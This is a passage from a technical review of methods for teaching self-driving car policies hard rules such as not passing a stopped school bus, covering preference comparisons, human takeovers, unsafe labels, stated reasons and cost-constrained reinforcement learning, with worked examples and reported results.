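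Comparisons about safety alone did better than mixed ones, on reward as well as violations.

### How large is the penalty?

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, judges reverse their usual choice in one comparison out of 1 + *e*<sup>gap</sup>. At a score gap of 5, that is about one in 150. At a gap of 10, it is about one in 22,000, and at a gap of 80, a reversal never happens in practice.

Suppose 1,000 people compare waiting with creeping and all of them choose waiting. This is strong evidence against a gap of 5, which would have produced about seven reversals. But a unanimous result has a 96% probability with a gap of 10 and is nearly certain with a gap of 80, so the answers can't distinguish between those two. The difference still affects how the car drives. If it loses one point per second of delay, a penalty of 10 keeps it behind the bus for only ten seconds, while a penalty of 80 keeps it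 there for eighty.

When the judges are unanimous, a larger gap between the scores always fits their choices slightly better, so in principle the gap could grow forever. In practice it stops growing when the engineers stop training or when they penalise large scores. Lin and Brown penalised large scores when they fitted the reward they added to the task reward, because the fitted scores were often much larger than the task's own. The final size of the learned penalty for crossing a red line therefore depends a good deal on a software setting.

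*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) proves that comparing outcomes can fail to identify the right action, even with unlimited data. In its example, a safe action is worth 0, and a gamble has equal chances of winning some amount or losing 10. The gamble is worth taking on average if the win is 11, but not if it is 9. In both cases, judges who compare the outcomes without error rank the win first, the safe result second and the loss last, so their answers can't show whether to take the gamble.

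The same is true of the bus. Judges who look only at outcomes may rank "passed and nothing happened" above "waited", and "waited" above "hit a child". They would give that ranking whether they accept a one-in-a-hundred risk of hitting a child or no risk at all. Mistakes would help, because people reverse themselves more often when two options are close, so their errors indicate how far apart the options are. Comparisons therefore give the program the least information about that distance when a red line is so clear that nobody errs.

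A defender of preferences can answer that the questions are at fault, and that judges could compare the illegal pass with longer and longer waits. If the penalty is 80 points and each second of waiting loses one point, then 12% of the answers should favour passing when the wait is 78 seconds, and half should when it is 80. Such answers give a good estimate of the penalty. If people still choose to wait when the delay is ten minutes, the penalty is above 600 points, which is enough to make the car wait for any ordinary school bus.

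This is a good reply, and it turns an abstract question of size into something an engineer can measure. But clips as short as Waymo's never show a long delay, so someone has to construct the comparison on purpose. That person must also already know to test passing a school bus, and by then they have written down much of the rule.

Judges could also compare risks instead of outcomes. Knox and colleagues point out that preferences between gambles reveal how much better or worse one outcome is than another, as von Neumann and Morgenstern showed in 1944. Suppose people are undecided between waiting twenty seconds and passing with a one-in-a-million chance of hitting a child. If waiting loses 20 points, hitting the child loses about 20 million. But a video can't show a one-in-a-million chance, so the judges would have to respond to a number on a screen, and it is hard to know how much to trust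 their answers.

### Violations that nobody sees

All of this supposes that the data contain the violation. Suppose that one clip in 100,000 shows a car passing a stopped school bus, and that a company collects 50,000 pairs of randomly chosen clips. The chance that none of the 100,000 clips shows the violation is

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{100{,}000}\right)^{100{,}000}\approx e^{-1}\approx 0.37$$

So there is a 37% chance that the judges never see it. To be 95% sure that they see it at least once, the company needs about 150,000 pairs. A single clip would hardly teach a reward model that the flashing lights are what matters.

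Generating many plans for each scene doesn't add rare scenes that are missing from the sample. Gen-Drive's 250,000 pairs came from 5,000 scenes. If one scene in 100,000 has a stopped bus, a random sample of 5,000 scenes will include no stopped bus about 95% of the time.

Rarity also affects the next stage, when reinforcement learning tunes the policy. In *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016) consider a car learning to overtake. Each drive earns −*r* if there is an accident and otherwise between −1 and 1, with more for a smooth, completed manoeuvre. If accidents have probability *p*, they lower the average reward by *pr*.

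Suppose a reckless policy earns 0.1 more reward than a cautious one on ordinary drives but crashes once in a thousand drives. With a crash penalty of 50, crashes lower its average reward by only 0.05 per drive, so it still scores higher. The penalty has to exceed 100 for the cautious policy to score higher. The required penalty grows in proportion to 1/*p*, where *p* is the probability of a crash. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want accidents to be as rare as one in a billion, which requires a penalty well above a billion.

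Such a penalty makes the reward extremely noisy. The variance of the return, which measures how much the total reward varies from drive to drive, is roughly *pr*². If *r* equals 1/*p*, the variance is also 1/*p*, or a billion. Estimating a policy's average reward to within 0.1 would then take about a hundred billion drives, and an accident would occur only once in a billion drives on average. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues add that subtracting a baseline from the reward, the standard way to reduce variance, only moves the noise into the estimate of the baseline.

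Researchers have used far smaller numbers. *Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees for Autonomous Driving* (2019) describes a policy that earned 1 for reaching its goal and lost between 1 and 5 for a collision. At a penalty of 5, a policy breaks even if it raises the chance of a collision by 2 percentage points and the chance of reaching the goal by 10 percentage points.

The argument applies to accidents more than to broken rules. Reckless overtaking saves time on almost every drive and is penalised only when it happens to cause an accident. Passing a stopped school bus, however, breaks the law every time, so the penalty needs to exceed only the value of the time saved at that bus, as long as the policy can recognise the situation. This is a strong reason to penalise the illegal pass itself and not just the injury that might follow, although doing so doesn't make stopped buses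 more common in training.

### Can simulation supply the rare cases?

A simulator can make rare events common. Engineers can place a stopped bus in every tenth drive, or stage scenes so that an accident happens in one drive out of ten. To keep the averages right, they then divide each accident's penalty by how many times more frequent they have made accidents. For an accident that naturally happens once in a billion drives, a penalty of a billion becomes 10, and the variance drops from about a billion to about ten. Staging also works for judges, who could see a few hundred simulated bus scenes in an afternoon.

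Simulation largely solves the problem of rarity for a red line that someone has thought of. It helps less with cases nobody listed, because a simulator that draws scenes at their natural frequency still needs a billion drives, on average, to produce a one-in-a-billion accident. Simulated children also have to step into the road the way real children do. More scenes of the same kind don't reduce the uncertainty about the size of the penalty unless the questions people are asked change too.

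Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues used a simulator to train a policy for a double merge, in which cars enter a stretch of road from both sides and many need to cross to the other side. Two sets of simulated cars learned against each other for ten rounds. The researchers still kept safety out of the learned part and gave it to a planner with hard constraints, but their experiment doesn't test whether this separation was necessary. They describe the experiment as a demonstration, used proprietary software, and give no accident rate.

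### Lucky drives

Most methods assume that people prefer the clip with the larger sum of rewards, called its partial return. This assumption may fail even when the judge sees the violation. Knox and colleagues illustrate the flaw with two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In the first, the car heads for the wall and the clip ends just before the crash. In the second, the car starts out about to crash but escapes with a scrape. Only the scrape lowers the reward during the clip, so the partial-return model predicts that people will prefer the first clip, even though the car is about to hit the wall.

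Knox and colleagues propose that people judge by regret instead, meaning how far each action fell short of the best one available:

$$\text{regret}=\sum_t\left[V^*(s_t)-Q^*(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

*V*\*(*s*) is the highest total reward the car can expect from state *s*. *Q*\*(*s*, *a*) is the total reward it can expect if it first takes action *a* and drives perfectly afterwards. The best action has a regret of zero. Suppose the crash has a reward of −100 and the scrape has a reward of −5. The car that drives at the wall could have received 0 by driving safely but now expects −100, so its regret is 100. The other car could not have avoided the scrape, so its regret is 0.

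Regret also does not depend on luck. If two clips show a car creeping past the school bus in the same way, but a child steps out in only one, their partial returns are far apart. Their regret is the same because the decision was the same. A judge who goes by outcomes may well prefer the clip without the child to one of a car waiting, because the drive looks smooth and harmless. Most clips of illegal passes would look like this, since most such passes hurt nobody.

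If people did judge by regret, engineers would learn more from comparisons. In the earlier example, such a judge prefers the gamble when the win is 11 and the safe action when it is 9, whatever outcome the clip shows. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons of this kind always yield a reward function whose best policies are the correct ones. But the judges have to know which action is best, so a reward model can learn the school-bus rule from them only if they know the rule and apply it.

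The evidence on how people judge is incomplete. Knox and colleagues collected preferences from Amazon Mechanical Turk workers about a grid-based delivery game that gave 50 points for reaching the destination and took away 50 for hitting a sheep. Regret predicted the workers' choices better than partial return did, and the rewards fitted with it led to better policies. But the game had no randomness, so it couldn't show whether people forgive a risk that happens to turn out well. The researchers suspect that people can judge by either measure, and that training or the questionnaire's design can influence which one they use.

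*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) acknowledges that partial return remains popular because it is simpler to use. Fitting a sum of rewards when judges go by regret isn't always harmful. In that case, which *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines, the fitted scores measure how good each action is relative to the best one. Lin and Brown note that a policy that maximises those scores is still the right one.

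### What the judge believes about the car

Regret is calculated as if the car will drive perfectly after the clip ends. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) question this assumption with the example of two roads to the same destination, a short one along the edge of a cliff and a long detour. A judge who believes the car drives perfectly prefers the cliff road. But training doesn't produce a perfect driver, and a car that learns to take the cliff road may make small errors and go over the edge, so the detour is the better choice.

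Dandekar and colleagues therefore replace the perfect driver in the regret formula with the driver the judge has in mind. To test the effect of mistaken beliefs, they used a small grid world with a goal and two cliffs, where the policy took random actions some of the time and a program played the judge. Accurate beliefs usually helped, but not by much. When the policy acted at random 50% of the time, its average return was −8.45 if the judge assumed no random actions and −7.36 if the judge assumed the true rate. At 30%, the returns were −4.07 and −3.70. At 10%, however, the policy did better when the judge wrongly assumed no random actions.

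They also studied how people judge simulated driving. One group first watched a video of the car driving well, a second watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched nothing. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips, each with a faster drive and a more cautious one. People who had seen the crashes favoured the cautious drives more than those who had seen good driving did. The effect was small but statistically significant (p = 0.015). The group without a video didn't differ significantly from either of the others.

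All the clips in those 15 pairs showed legal driving, so the study didn't test whether a confident judge would also excuse an illegal pass. To check attention, Dandekar and colleagues also included one pair in which a car ran a red light and another in which a car hit a guardrail, and dropped anyone who didn't strongly and confidently prefer the good driving. This and other quality checks left 146 of the 259 participants, and the researchers analysed 138 of them to keep the groups equal. Many of those who failed the checks may just have been careless, but a company that collects labels from the public can't assume its judges will be unanimous and error-free, like those in Lin and Brown's theorem.

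Dandekar and colleagues advise engineers to tell judges about the car's known limits and to keep showing them how the current policy drives. This is sensible when judges are choosing between a fast lane change and a slow one. At a stopped school bus, however, the car's skill shouldn't matter, because the law forbids even a perfect driver to pass. A comparison alone doesn't record whether the judge chose waiting because passing is illegal or because the car seemed unlikely to brake in time. If the reason was braking, the preference may disappear as the car improves. An "unsafe" label with a stated reason would show which concern the judge had.

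## Learning from takeovers, unsafe labels and stated reasons

Suppose a policy generates two plans for the stopped school bus, one that creeps past and one that passes at normal speed. A judge who has to choose between them will pick creeping, because it leaves more time to react if a child steps out. Training then raises the score of creeping relative to passing at speed. Both plans are illegal, but the judge can't record that by choosing between them. The judge would prefer a plan that waits, but can only choose it if someone generates it and pairs it with one of the other two.

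With negative feedback, a person judges one trajectory on its own. A judge can label both plans unsafe, and a safety driver can brake as the car starts to pass, even if the policy had no better option. An "unsafe" label also places a trajectory on the unsafe side of a fixed threshold, which comparisons don't provide.

### Takeovers

A takeover both stops a violation and marks it. *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation* (Peng, Mo et al., 2025) uses takeovers as training data, without a reward function. A person watches the policy drive in a simulator and can take control at any time by pressing a button. At every step while the person drives, the program records both the person's action *a*<sub>h</sub>, which the car carries out, and the action *a*<sub>n</sub> that the policy would have taken.

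The program also trains a value function *Q*(*s*, *a*), which scores each action in each state, and the policy learns to choose the action with the highest value. During takeovers, training pulls the value of the person's action towards +1 and that of the overridden action towards −1:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{label}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\big(Q(s,a_h)-1\big)^2+\big(Q(s,a_n)+1\big)^2\right]$$

Steps that the policy drove alone have no label. A second term fills them in by requiring each action's value to match the discounted value of the best action at the next step:

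$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{spread}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\Big(Q(s,a)-\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\Big)^2\right]$$

Suppose the car approaches the school bus and the supervisor brakes just as the car starts to pass. Braking is now worth about 1 and continuing about −1. Once the policy has learned to brake there, the best action at that moment is worth 1, so with γ = 0.9 the action one step earlier is worth 0.9 and the one before that 0.81. The positive value spreads backwards, while the −1 stays with the overridden action and others that the network represents similarly. This is roughly right for the school bus, since the car may legally drive up to it but not pass it.

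Peng and colleagues explain why training fails with a seemingly simpler method, a reward of +1 for the person's actions and −1 for the overridden ones. The car never carries out the overridden action, so its consequences are unknown and the program can't compute its long-term value. The policy can also get +1 repeatedly by driving badly enough to keep the person in control. In a preliminary experiment, a policy trained this way learned nothing.

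They tested their method in the MetaDrive simulator, in heavy traffic with obstacles and parked vehicles. A real person supervised every run that used takeovers. In the table, TD3 is ordinary reinforcement learning with a hand-written reward, and SAC-Lagrangian also has a cost limit. HG-DAgger and IWR are earlier takeover methods that copy the person's corrections without teaching the car to avoid the actions the person overrode.

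| Method | Training steps | Crashes in training | Crashes per test drive | Test drives that reached the destination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 1,000,000 | 1,740 | 0.47 | 70% |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 1,000,000 | 1,840 | 0.72 | 73% |
| HG-DAgger | 51,000 | 56 | 1.98 | 5% |
| IWR | 45,000 | 52 | 1.46 | 47% |
| Proxy values without spreading | 40,500 | 70 | 1.28 | 22% |
| Proxy values | 40,000 | 77 | 0.90 | 86% |
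| Human driver | – | – | 0.39 | 97% |

Proxy value propagation learned to reach the destination far faster than the other methods, but the evidence that it learned to drive safely is weaker. It crashed 77 times in training, compared with 1,740 times for TD3, but TD3 trained for 25 times as many steps. Its crash rate was 1.9 per 1,000 steps and TD3's was 1.7, so its low total comes from the short training. Without a supervisor, its policy crashed about twice as often per drive as the TD3 policy, although it completed more of its drives. The study counted crashes but not traffic offences.

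Takeovers become less frequent as the policy improves, so a single takeover for a rare violation, such as one at a school bus, could have little effect on training among thousands of ordinary steps. Peng and colleagues therefore draw half of each training batch from the steps in which a person had control. In CARLA, another driving simulator, 73% of test drives reached the destination with this balance and 33% without it.

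### Takeovers in a real car

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Learning to Mastery*, applied proxy values to a real vehicle on the campus roads of Tianjin University. Their method, H-DSAC, predicts a range of possible values for each action instead of a single number. In MetaDrive, over three repetitions, it had 0.31 crashes per test drive, compared with 0.65 for proxy value propagation and 0.47 for DSAC, the reinforcement learning method it builds on. It reached the destination in 83% of drives, compared with 80% for proxy value propagation and 77% for DSAC.

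The vehicle learned from scratch over 100,000 steps at ten steps per second, or about 2.8 hours of driving. A safety driver could take over with a button, the steering wheel or the pedals. For the first 10,000 steps, the car moved almost at random and the driver took over often. Takeovers then declined, rose at about 50,000 steps when pedestrians, cyclists and other vehicles made the scenes harder, and fell again. By 80,000 steps, the car could complete the training route without help. On test drives, it stopped for a crossing pedestrian, and on a second route it steered around an obstacle and got through a busy intersection.

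The experiment shows that a person's takeovers can train a real car in an afternoon. It provides little evidence about how safely the car then drove, because Li and colleagues did not test another method on the road for comparison and report neither the number of safety drivers nor the number of violations.

The policy's inputs would also prevent it from learning the school-bus rule. It receives its own speed and position in the lane, the next 30 points of the route, and 240 distances to nearby objects, none of which shows whether a bus's lights are flashing. On the second route, the policy successfully drove past a stationary vehicle. If a supervisor then braked for a school bus, the policy would get a +1 for stopping in a situation that looked just like one in which it had correctly driven on.

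### Unsafe labels on segments

An evaluator can also watch a recording and mark the unsafe parts. In *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri use such labels to learn a cost function, which gives an action in a state a cost of 1 if it is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. They assume the reward is already known, for instance because it measures travel time, and train the policy to earn reward while keeping the learned cost under a limit.

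The evaluator watches a whole trajectory. The program then cuts it into segments of equal length, and the evaluator marks a segment unsafe if anything unsafe happens in it. This strict rule makes the answers more consistent, but it doesn't show which step was unsafe. In principle, the probability that a segment is safe is the product of the probabilities that each of its steps is safe. Over 500 steps that are each 99% likely to be safe, the product is only 0.7%, and numbers this small make training unstable.

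Chirra and colleagues therefore give every step the label of its segment and train a classifier on the steps. If a step of some kind occurs *g* times in safe segments and *b* times in unsafe ones, the best estimate that it is safe is

$$p_{\text{safe}}=\frac{g}{g+b}$$

and the program assigns a cost of 1 when this is below one half. Driving along an empty street might occur 300 times in safe segments and 100 times in unsafe ones, which gives 0.75 and no cost. Rolling past a bus with flashing lights occurs only in unsafe segments, so it gets 0 and a cost of 1. But suppose that most cars in the data slow down before the bus and then pass it illegally. Slowing down might then occur 40 times in safe segments and 60 times in unsafe ones. It gets 0.4, and the program wrongly treats it as a violation.

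If the labels are correct and cover every situation, the learned cost is never below the true cost, so a policy that keeps the learned cost under the limit also keeps the true cost under it. The drawback is excessive caution, which can sustain itself because a policy that avoids a harmless situation collects no new labels to correct the mistake. Chirra and colleagues suspect that this made their policies overcautious when they kept only recent labels.

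Only single-step segments rule out these errors completely. The driving experiments needed them because an untrained policy drove so badly that any longer segment would have been unsafe. To reduce labeling, the program showed the evaluator only trajectories with enough states not found in earlier trajectories. The evaluator still saw about 6,200 trajectories for a blocked road, 3,500 for a lane change and 2,900 for overtaking against oncoming traffic. Each trajectory had 100 steps, so each task required between about 290,000 and 620,000 labels.

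A script with access to the true cost, rather than people, supplied all the labels. The tasks ran in extended versions of Driver, the small simulator from the preference studies, with costs for speeding, leaving the road, reversing and getting too close to other cars. Over six runs per task, the policies had far fewer violations than one trained on reward alone and about as few as one trained on the true cost. In seven other simulated tasks that allowed no violations, the average violation rate ranged from 0 to 1.9% of steps. Chirra and colleagues acknowledge that real labels would be noisier and call for experiments with people.

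### Stated reasons

Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, add a reason to each comparison. Their method, DROPJ, asks whether the left clip is safe and whether the right clip is safe. Only if both are safe does it ask which one the judge prefers. The answers set the label for training the reward model:

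| Judge's answers | Label for the left clip |
|---|---|
| Left safe, right unsafe | 1 |
| Both safe, left preferred | 0.75 |
| Both safe, no preference | 0.5 |
| Both unsafe | 0.5 |

In the Bradley–Terry formula, a label of 0.75 fits best when the left clip scores about 1.1 points higher. With a label of 1, as with unanimous judges, a wider gap always fits better. Ordinary preference learning gives every clear choice a label of 1, so a preference for a slightly smoother turn can push the scores as far apart as a violation can. DROPJ reserves the label of 1 for safety. Kazantzidis and colleagues present a theorem that this gives safety priority, but the proof sets no limit on violations. It shows only that safety answers influence the reward model more than other answers do while the model's predictions are uncertain.

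DROPJ also doesn't fully solve the problem of comparing two bad plans. If one clip shows a car creeping past the bus and the other shows a car passing at speed, the judge labels both unsafe and the program records a tie. The comparison no longer favors creeping, but it doesn't penalize either plan. To learn that passing is wrong, the program needs a comparison in which one of the cars waits.

The experiments used a simple car-racing game in which driving on the grass or kerb counts as unsafe. The researchers recorded 600 drives and used them to train a world model, a network that predicts how the scene will change after each action. A person then drove inside the world model for about five minutes, deliberately entering unsafe areas, and judged 500 pairs of clips from those drives. The researchers trained a reward model on these judgements, and a planner used it to choose the car's actions.

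Over ten test drives per method, the car spent significantly less time on the grass with DROPJ than with plain preferences (p = 0.004) or with preferences that allowed ties (p = 0.02). With DROPJ, it also slowed down for turns, covered less of the track, and scored significantly lower than with preferences that allowed ties. Giving reasons took the judge little extra time, about 7.9 seconds per pair instead of 7.4. In the same study, labeling a single step took 1.66 seconds. At that speed, a person would need about 134 hours to supply the labels for the overtaking task of Chirra and colleagues.

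One person gave most of the feedback, and a second repeated the DROPJ questions. Among the pairs both answered, they disagreed on about 2% of those with an unsafe clip and 23% of those without one. This fits the assumption, used in Lin and Brown's proof, that people agree more about safety than about style, although two people are a very small sample. A car trained on the second person's answers never touched the grass in its tests.

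The method tolerates mistakes about style much better than mistakes about safety. When the researchers corrupted 60% of the answers about pairs in which both cars stayed on the road, the car still kept almost entirely off the grass. When they corrupted more than 15% of the answers about pairs with an unsafe clip, its driving broke down.

The advantage was less clear in a harder version of the game with potholes and other cars. Labelling all three safety reasons 1 and ordinary preferences 0.75 led to fewer collisions with cars than labelling everything 1, but more driving on grass and over potholes. Kazantzidis and colleagues suggest that ordinary preferences also helped safety, because the judge had disfavoured clips in which the car headed for an obstacle without yet hitting it. Lowering the label on those preferences would have weakened the training signal to avoid obstacles early.

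Adjusting the labels could still set priorities among the reasons. In a version with potholes but no other cars, lowering the pothole label from 1 to 0.95 made the car stay on the road and hit more potholes, and lowering the grass label had the opposite effect. This is useful for ranking faults but risky for rules the car must never break, because a small change in a number an engineer picks can decide which rule it breaks.

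### Tuning an existing policy with few unsafe examples

Safe driving data is plentiful, but unsafe data is scarce. *PREFINE* (Verma, Kulur and colleagues, 2026) starts with a policy that already performs its task well and tunes it on 100 safe and 20 unsafe trajectories. At each state in a trajectory, the method samples an action from the current policy and compares it with the recorded action. It treats the recorded action as better if the trajectory is safe, and the policy's action as better if the trajectory is unsafe. It then applies the direct preference optimisation loss to these pairs, along with a term that makes the policy imitate the safe recordings.

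The program thus turns an unsafe label back into a comparison. If an unsafe recording shows a car creeping past the school bus, and the current policy would pass at normal speed, the program marks passing at normal speed as the better action. Verma and colleagues acknowledge that the sampled action is sometimes worse. They rely on it being better on average, and on the imitation term to limit the damage.

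They tested PREFINE on twelve simulated control tasks, such as running robots and small vehicles that had to reach a goal. None involved road traffic, and no people took part. The original policies had between 1.9 and 9.8 times the permitted cost. These are the results after training, averaged over several datasets and cost thresholds:

| Method | Tasks within the cost limit |
|---|---|
| Copying the safe trajectories only | 6 of 12 |
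| Bradley–Terry preference learning | 7 of 12 |
| SafeDICE (imitation with a learned cost) | 10 of 12 |
| CPQ (reinforcement learning with a learned cost) | 10 of 12 |
| PREFINE | 11 of 12 |

PREFINE exceeded the limit in one task, by 23%. It usually kept more of the original reward than the other methods, but the loss varied widely. One running robot kept all of its reward, while a rolling ball's reward fell from 0.95 to 0.41. Tuning took about an hour and a half in one task, compared with more than ten hours for SafeDICE and CPQ.

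This is a weak test for a rule that must never be broken, as is any limit on average cost. A script labelled a trajectory safe if its total cost was below a threshold, so a "safe" example could still contain some violations. For the school bus, an engineer would have to set the threshold low enough that a single illegal pass makes a trajectory unsafe.

### When supervisors are silent, late or wrong

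Takeover methods also learn from the supervisor's inaction. Peng and colleagues treat the absence of a takeover as a sign that the policy is driving as the supervisor wants. If the car creeps past a school bus while the supervisor is glancing away, or the supervisor thinks creeping is allowed, the pass goes into the training data as acceptable driving. Peng and colleagues state that they assume the supervisor is attentive throughout training, and they suggest that the policy ask for help when it is uncertain. But the policy may not be uncertain at a school bus if nobody has ever corrected it there.

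A takeover also doesn't show whether the person intervened because the car was dangerous or because it was slow or clumsy, and the overridden action gets −1 in either case. A supervisor who loses patience behind the bus and drives around it would teach the policy that waiting is wrong. DROPJ's questions avoid this confusion, at least when the judge knows the law.

Reaction time causes another error. If a supervisor takes one second to react and the car makes ten decisions per second, about ten wrong actions go by without getting a −1. The correction that follows has a value of +1, which spreads back to them, so with γ = 0.99 the action ten steps before the takeover gets a value of about 0.90. Peng and colleagues note that an earlier method, COACH, accounts for human delay and theirs doesn't. Labelling recordings between rounds of training, as Chirra and colleagues do, removes the time pressure,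 but the evaluator then has to choose between long segments, whose labels also count against harmless steps, and hundreds of thousands of short ones.

All of these methods depend on someone encountering the violation. Showing evaluators only new situations saves labels, but they can only label situations the policy has already reached. DROPJ partly solves this by letting a person drive into danger on purpose in the learned simulator, though the recordings used to train the simulator must already contain similar events. The reward model may also learn to rely on the wrong feature. The car still drove well when Kazantzidis and colleagues changed the colour of either the road or the grass, but it did much worse when they changed both, probably because the reward model had learned to reward grey and penalise green. A model trained on a few school buses might similarly learn to stop for large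 yellow vehicles and ignore the lights.

Supervisors can also drive poorly after taking over, and Peng and colleagues found that this damages what the policy learns. They propose defining a cost function in the simulator and training the policy under a constraint on that cost, so an engineer still has to write down what counts as a violation.

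## Cost limits during training

Once someone has defined a violation, engineers can use the definition in training as a soft penalty or as a cost limit.

A cost limit turns driving into a constrained Markov decision process. This adds a cost *c*(*s*, *a*) to the usual states, actions and rewards, and the best policy is the one that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\;J_R(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}c(s_t,a_t)\right]\le d$$

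*J*<sub>R</sub> is the expected total reward, *J*<sub>C</sub> is the expected total cost, and *d* is the limit on that cost. For the school bus, the cost could be 1 when the car illegally passes a stopped bus and 0 otherwise. If the discount factor γ is 1, *J*<sub>C</sub> is the expected number of illegal passes per trip, and a limit of 0.01 allows one pass per hundred trips on average. A smaller γ gives later violations less weight. At γ = 0.99, a pass 100 steps into the trip counts as only about 0.37, so a policy could commit about 2.7 times as many passes at that point as it could with γ = 1 and still meet the limit.

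A problem can have several costs, each with its own limit, so engineers can count illegal passes separately from collisions. A cost can come from a written rule or from a model fitted to labels of unsafe behavior, such as Chirra and colleagues' model.

### A price that rises and falls

The usual way to train under a cost limit is the Lagrangian method, which Li, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Human-aligned Safe Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Dense Traffic*, write as

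$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\;J_R(\pi)-\lambda\big(J_C(\pi)-d\big)$$

The Lagrange multiplier λ acts as the price of a violation. Training alternates between two steps. First, reinforcement learning improves the policy on the reward *r* − λ*c*, with the price held fixed. Then the program compares the policy's cost with the limit and adjusts the price, using a step size α:

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\lambda+\alpha\,(J_C-d)\big)$$

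Suppose the policy makes 0.05 illegal passes per trip, the limit is 0.01 and the step size is 10. The penalty for each illegal pass rises by 10 × (0.05 − 0.01) = 0.4 at every update until the policy changes. If the policy stops passing buses altogether, the penalty falls by 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 per update.

Suppose that one trip in twenty meets a stopped bus, every stop lasts 20 seconds, and each second saved earns one point. A policy that always passes has a cost of 0.05, so the penalty for passing rises from 0 to 20 points in 50 updates. Above 20, waiting scores higher. If the policy adapts fully between updates, the car then always waits, and the penalty falls by 0.1 per update until it drops below 20. The car then passes again, and the penalty rises by 0.4. Over many updates the car passes one-fifth of the time, which gives an average cost of exactly 0.01. Li and colleagues list such oscillation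 among the weaknesses of this family of methods, along with sensitivity to settings and heavy computation in large problems.

The best policy under this limit waits at four out of five stopped buses and passes the fifth. If breaking the rule increases reward, a policy trained to maximise reward will break it as often as a limit above zero allows.

### When a fixed penalty gives the same policy

A soft penalty, whose price never changes, can still produce the same policy as a cost limit. Suppose policy π is the best one under a fixed penalty λ, and its cost happens to equal *d*. Any rival policy π′ that respects the limit then satisfies

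$$J_R(\pi')\;\le\;J_R(\pi)-\lambda\big(d-J_C(\pi')\big)\;\le\;J_R(\pi)$$

The first inequality holds because π′ does no better than π under the penalty, and the second because the cost of π′ is at most *d*. So π also earns the most reward of any policy within the limit.

Suppose that stops are equally likely to last any time from 0 to 50 seconds, and that the car can tell how long each one will take. With a penalty of 40 points, the car passes a bus only if waiting would take more than 40 seconds, which is one bus in five. A cost limit of 0.01 leads to the same policy. But in a district where stops last up to 100 seconds, the car would pass three buses in five under the same penalty, and the cost would triple to 0.03. Training under the limit would instead raise the penalty to 80 points.

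If every stop lasts exactly 20 seconds, no penalty reliably gives the right policy. The car always passes if the penalty is 19 points and always waits if it is 21. At 20 the options tie, so training could end with either. Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024) prove this more generally in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*. In some constrained problems, every best policy must sometimes choose at random, whereas a problem with only a reward always has a best policy that doesn't. Any reward function that makes the right mixture optimal therefore makes an unsafe policy optimal too.

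They also prove that two tasks with the same limit may need different penalties to produce the right policy. Suppose a second saved is worth one point on an ordinary trip and three on an urgent one. Under the limit, the car should pass one bus in five on both trips. A penalty can produce that mix only if passing and waiting score the same, which happens at a penalty of 20 on the ordinary trip and 60 on the urgent one.

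### When the goal or the traffic changes

*Interactively Learning Preference Constraints in Linear Bandits* (Lindner, Tschiatschek and colleagues, 2022) tested penalties against constraints in an extended version of Driver, the small simulator from the preference studies. The reward covered only the task of holding a target speed. A separate cost, with a limit of 1, was a weighted sum of faults, including leaving the street, reversing, speeding and getting too close to other cars. The researchers compared a controller that kept the cost under the limit with controllers that subtracted the cost from the reward, using many penalty weights.

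They then changed the goal so that the car had to pull over to the right. A penalty that suited the original task was now too strong, and the car didn't pull over. In another test, they kept the original goal but blocked the road with three vehicles. The penalty was then too weak, and the car tried to squeeze between the vehicles to keep its speed. The constrained controller pulled over safely in the first test and stopped before the blockage in the second.

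Each of the three situations needed a different penalty weight. In each, a controller using the smallest weight that kept the cost under the limit still earned less reward than the constrained controller. This is consistent with the 20-second stop, where a slight increase in the penalty switches the car directly from always passing to always waiting.

The experiment supports writing safety as a limit, but it doesn't show that a trained policy stays safe in new traffic, because the researchers computed a new controller for each situation and kept only the limit the same. The limit applied to the sum of all faults, so it didn't strictly forbid any one of them. A moment off the street added only 0.3, so a drive could include one and still stay under 1.

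Lindner and colleagues also studied how to learn such a constraint when only people can judge whether a controller is acceptable. To find the best acceptable controller, their program tests ready-made controllers in simulation and receives a yes or no for each one it tests. It skips any that is clearly unacceptable or earns less reward than one already known to be acceptable.

To guarantee finding the right controller 95% of the time, the program needed about 100,000 answers. With narrower margins of error chosen by hand, it needed about 1,000 and still found the right controller in the tests, but without the guarantee. The judge in the DROPJ study took 7.4 seconds per answer. At that rate, 100,000 answers would take about 200 hours and 1,000 would take about two. A program supplied all the answers, so nobody has yet shown that people could give them consistently.

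### Limits inferred from safe driving

People can also reveal limits through their driving. A driver turning left and one turning right have different goals, and one may be in more of a hurry, but both keep their distance and stay on the road. In a 2024 study, Lindner and colleagues infer these shared limits from such demonstrations without knowing what each driver wanted.

Lindner and colleagues' method, CoCoRL, describes each driver by the averages of features such as speed or time spent close to other cars. It assumes that every driver meets the true limits and that each cost is a weighted sum of the features. Suppose one driver averages 0.2 on speeding and 0 on closeness, and another averages 0 and 0.4. A policy that averages 0.1 and 0.2 is halfway between them, so each of its costs is the average of theirs and can't exceed a limit that both drivers meet. The same holds for every mixture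 of the drivers' averages. CoCoRL treats only these mixtures as safe and searches among them for the policy with the most reward on the new task. Lindner and colleagues prove that this set contains only safe policies, and that no larger set is certain to be safe without further assumptions.

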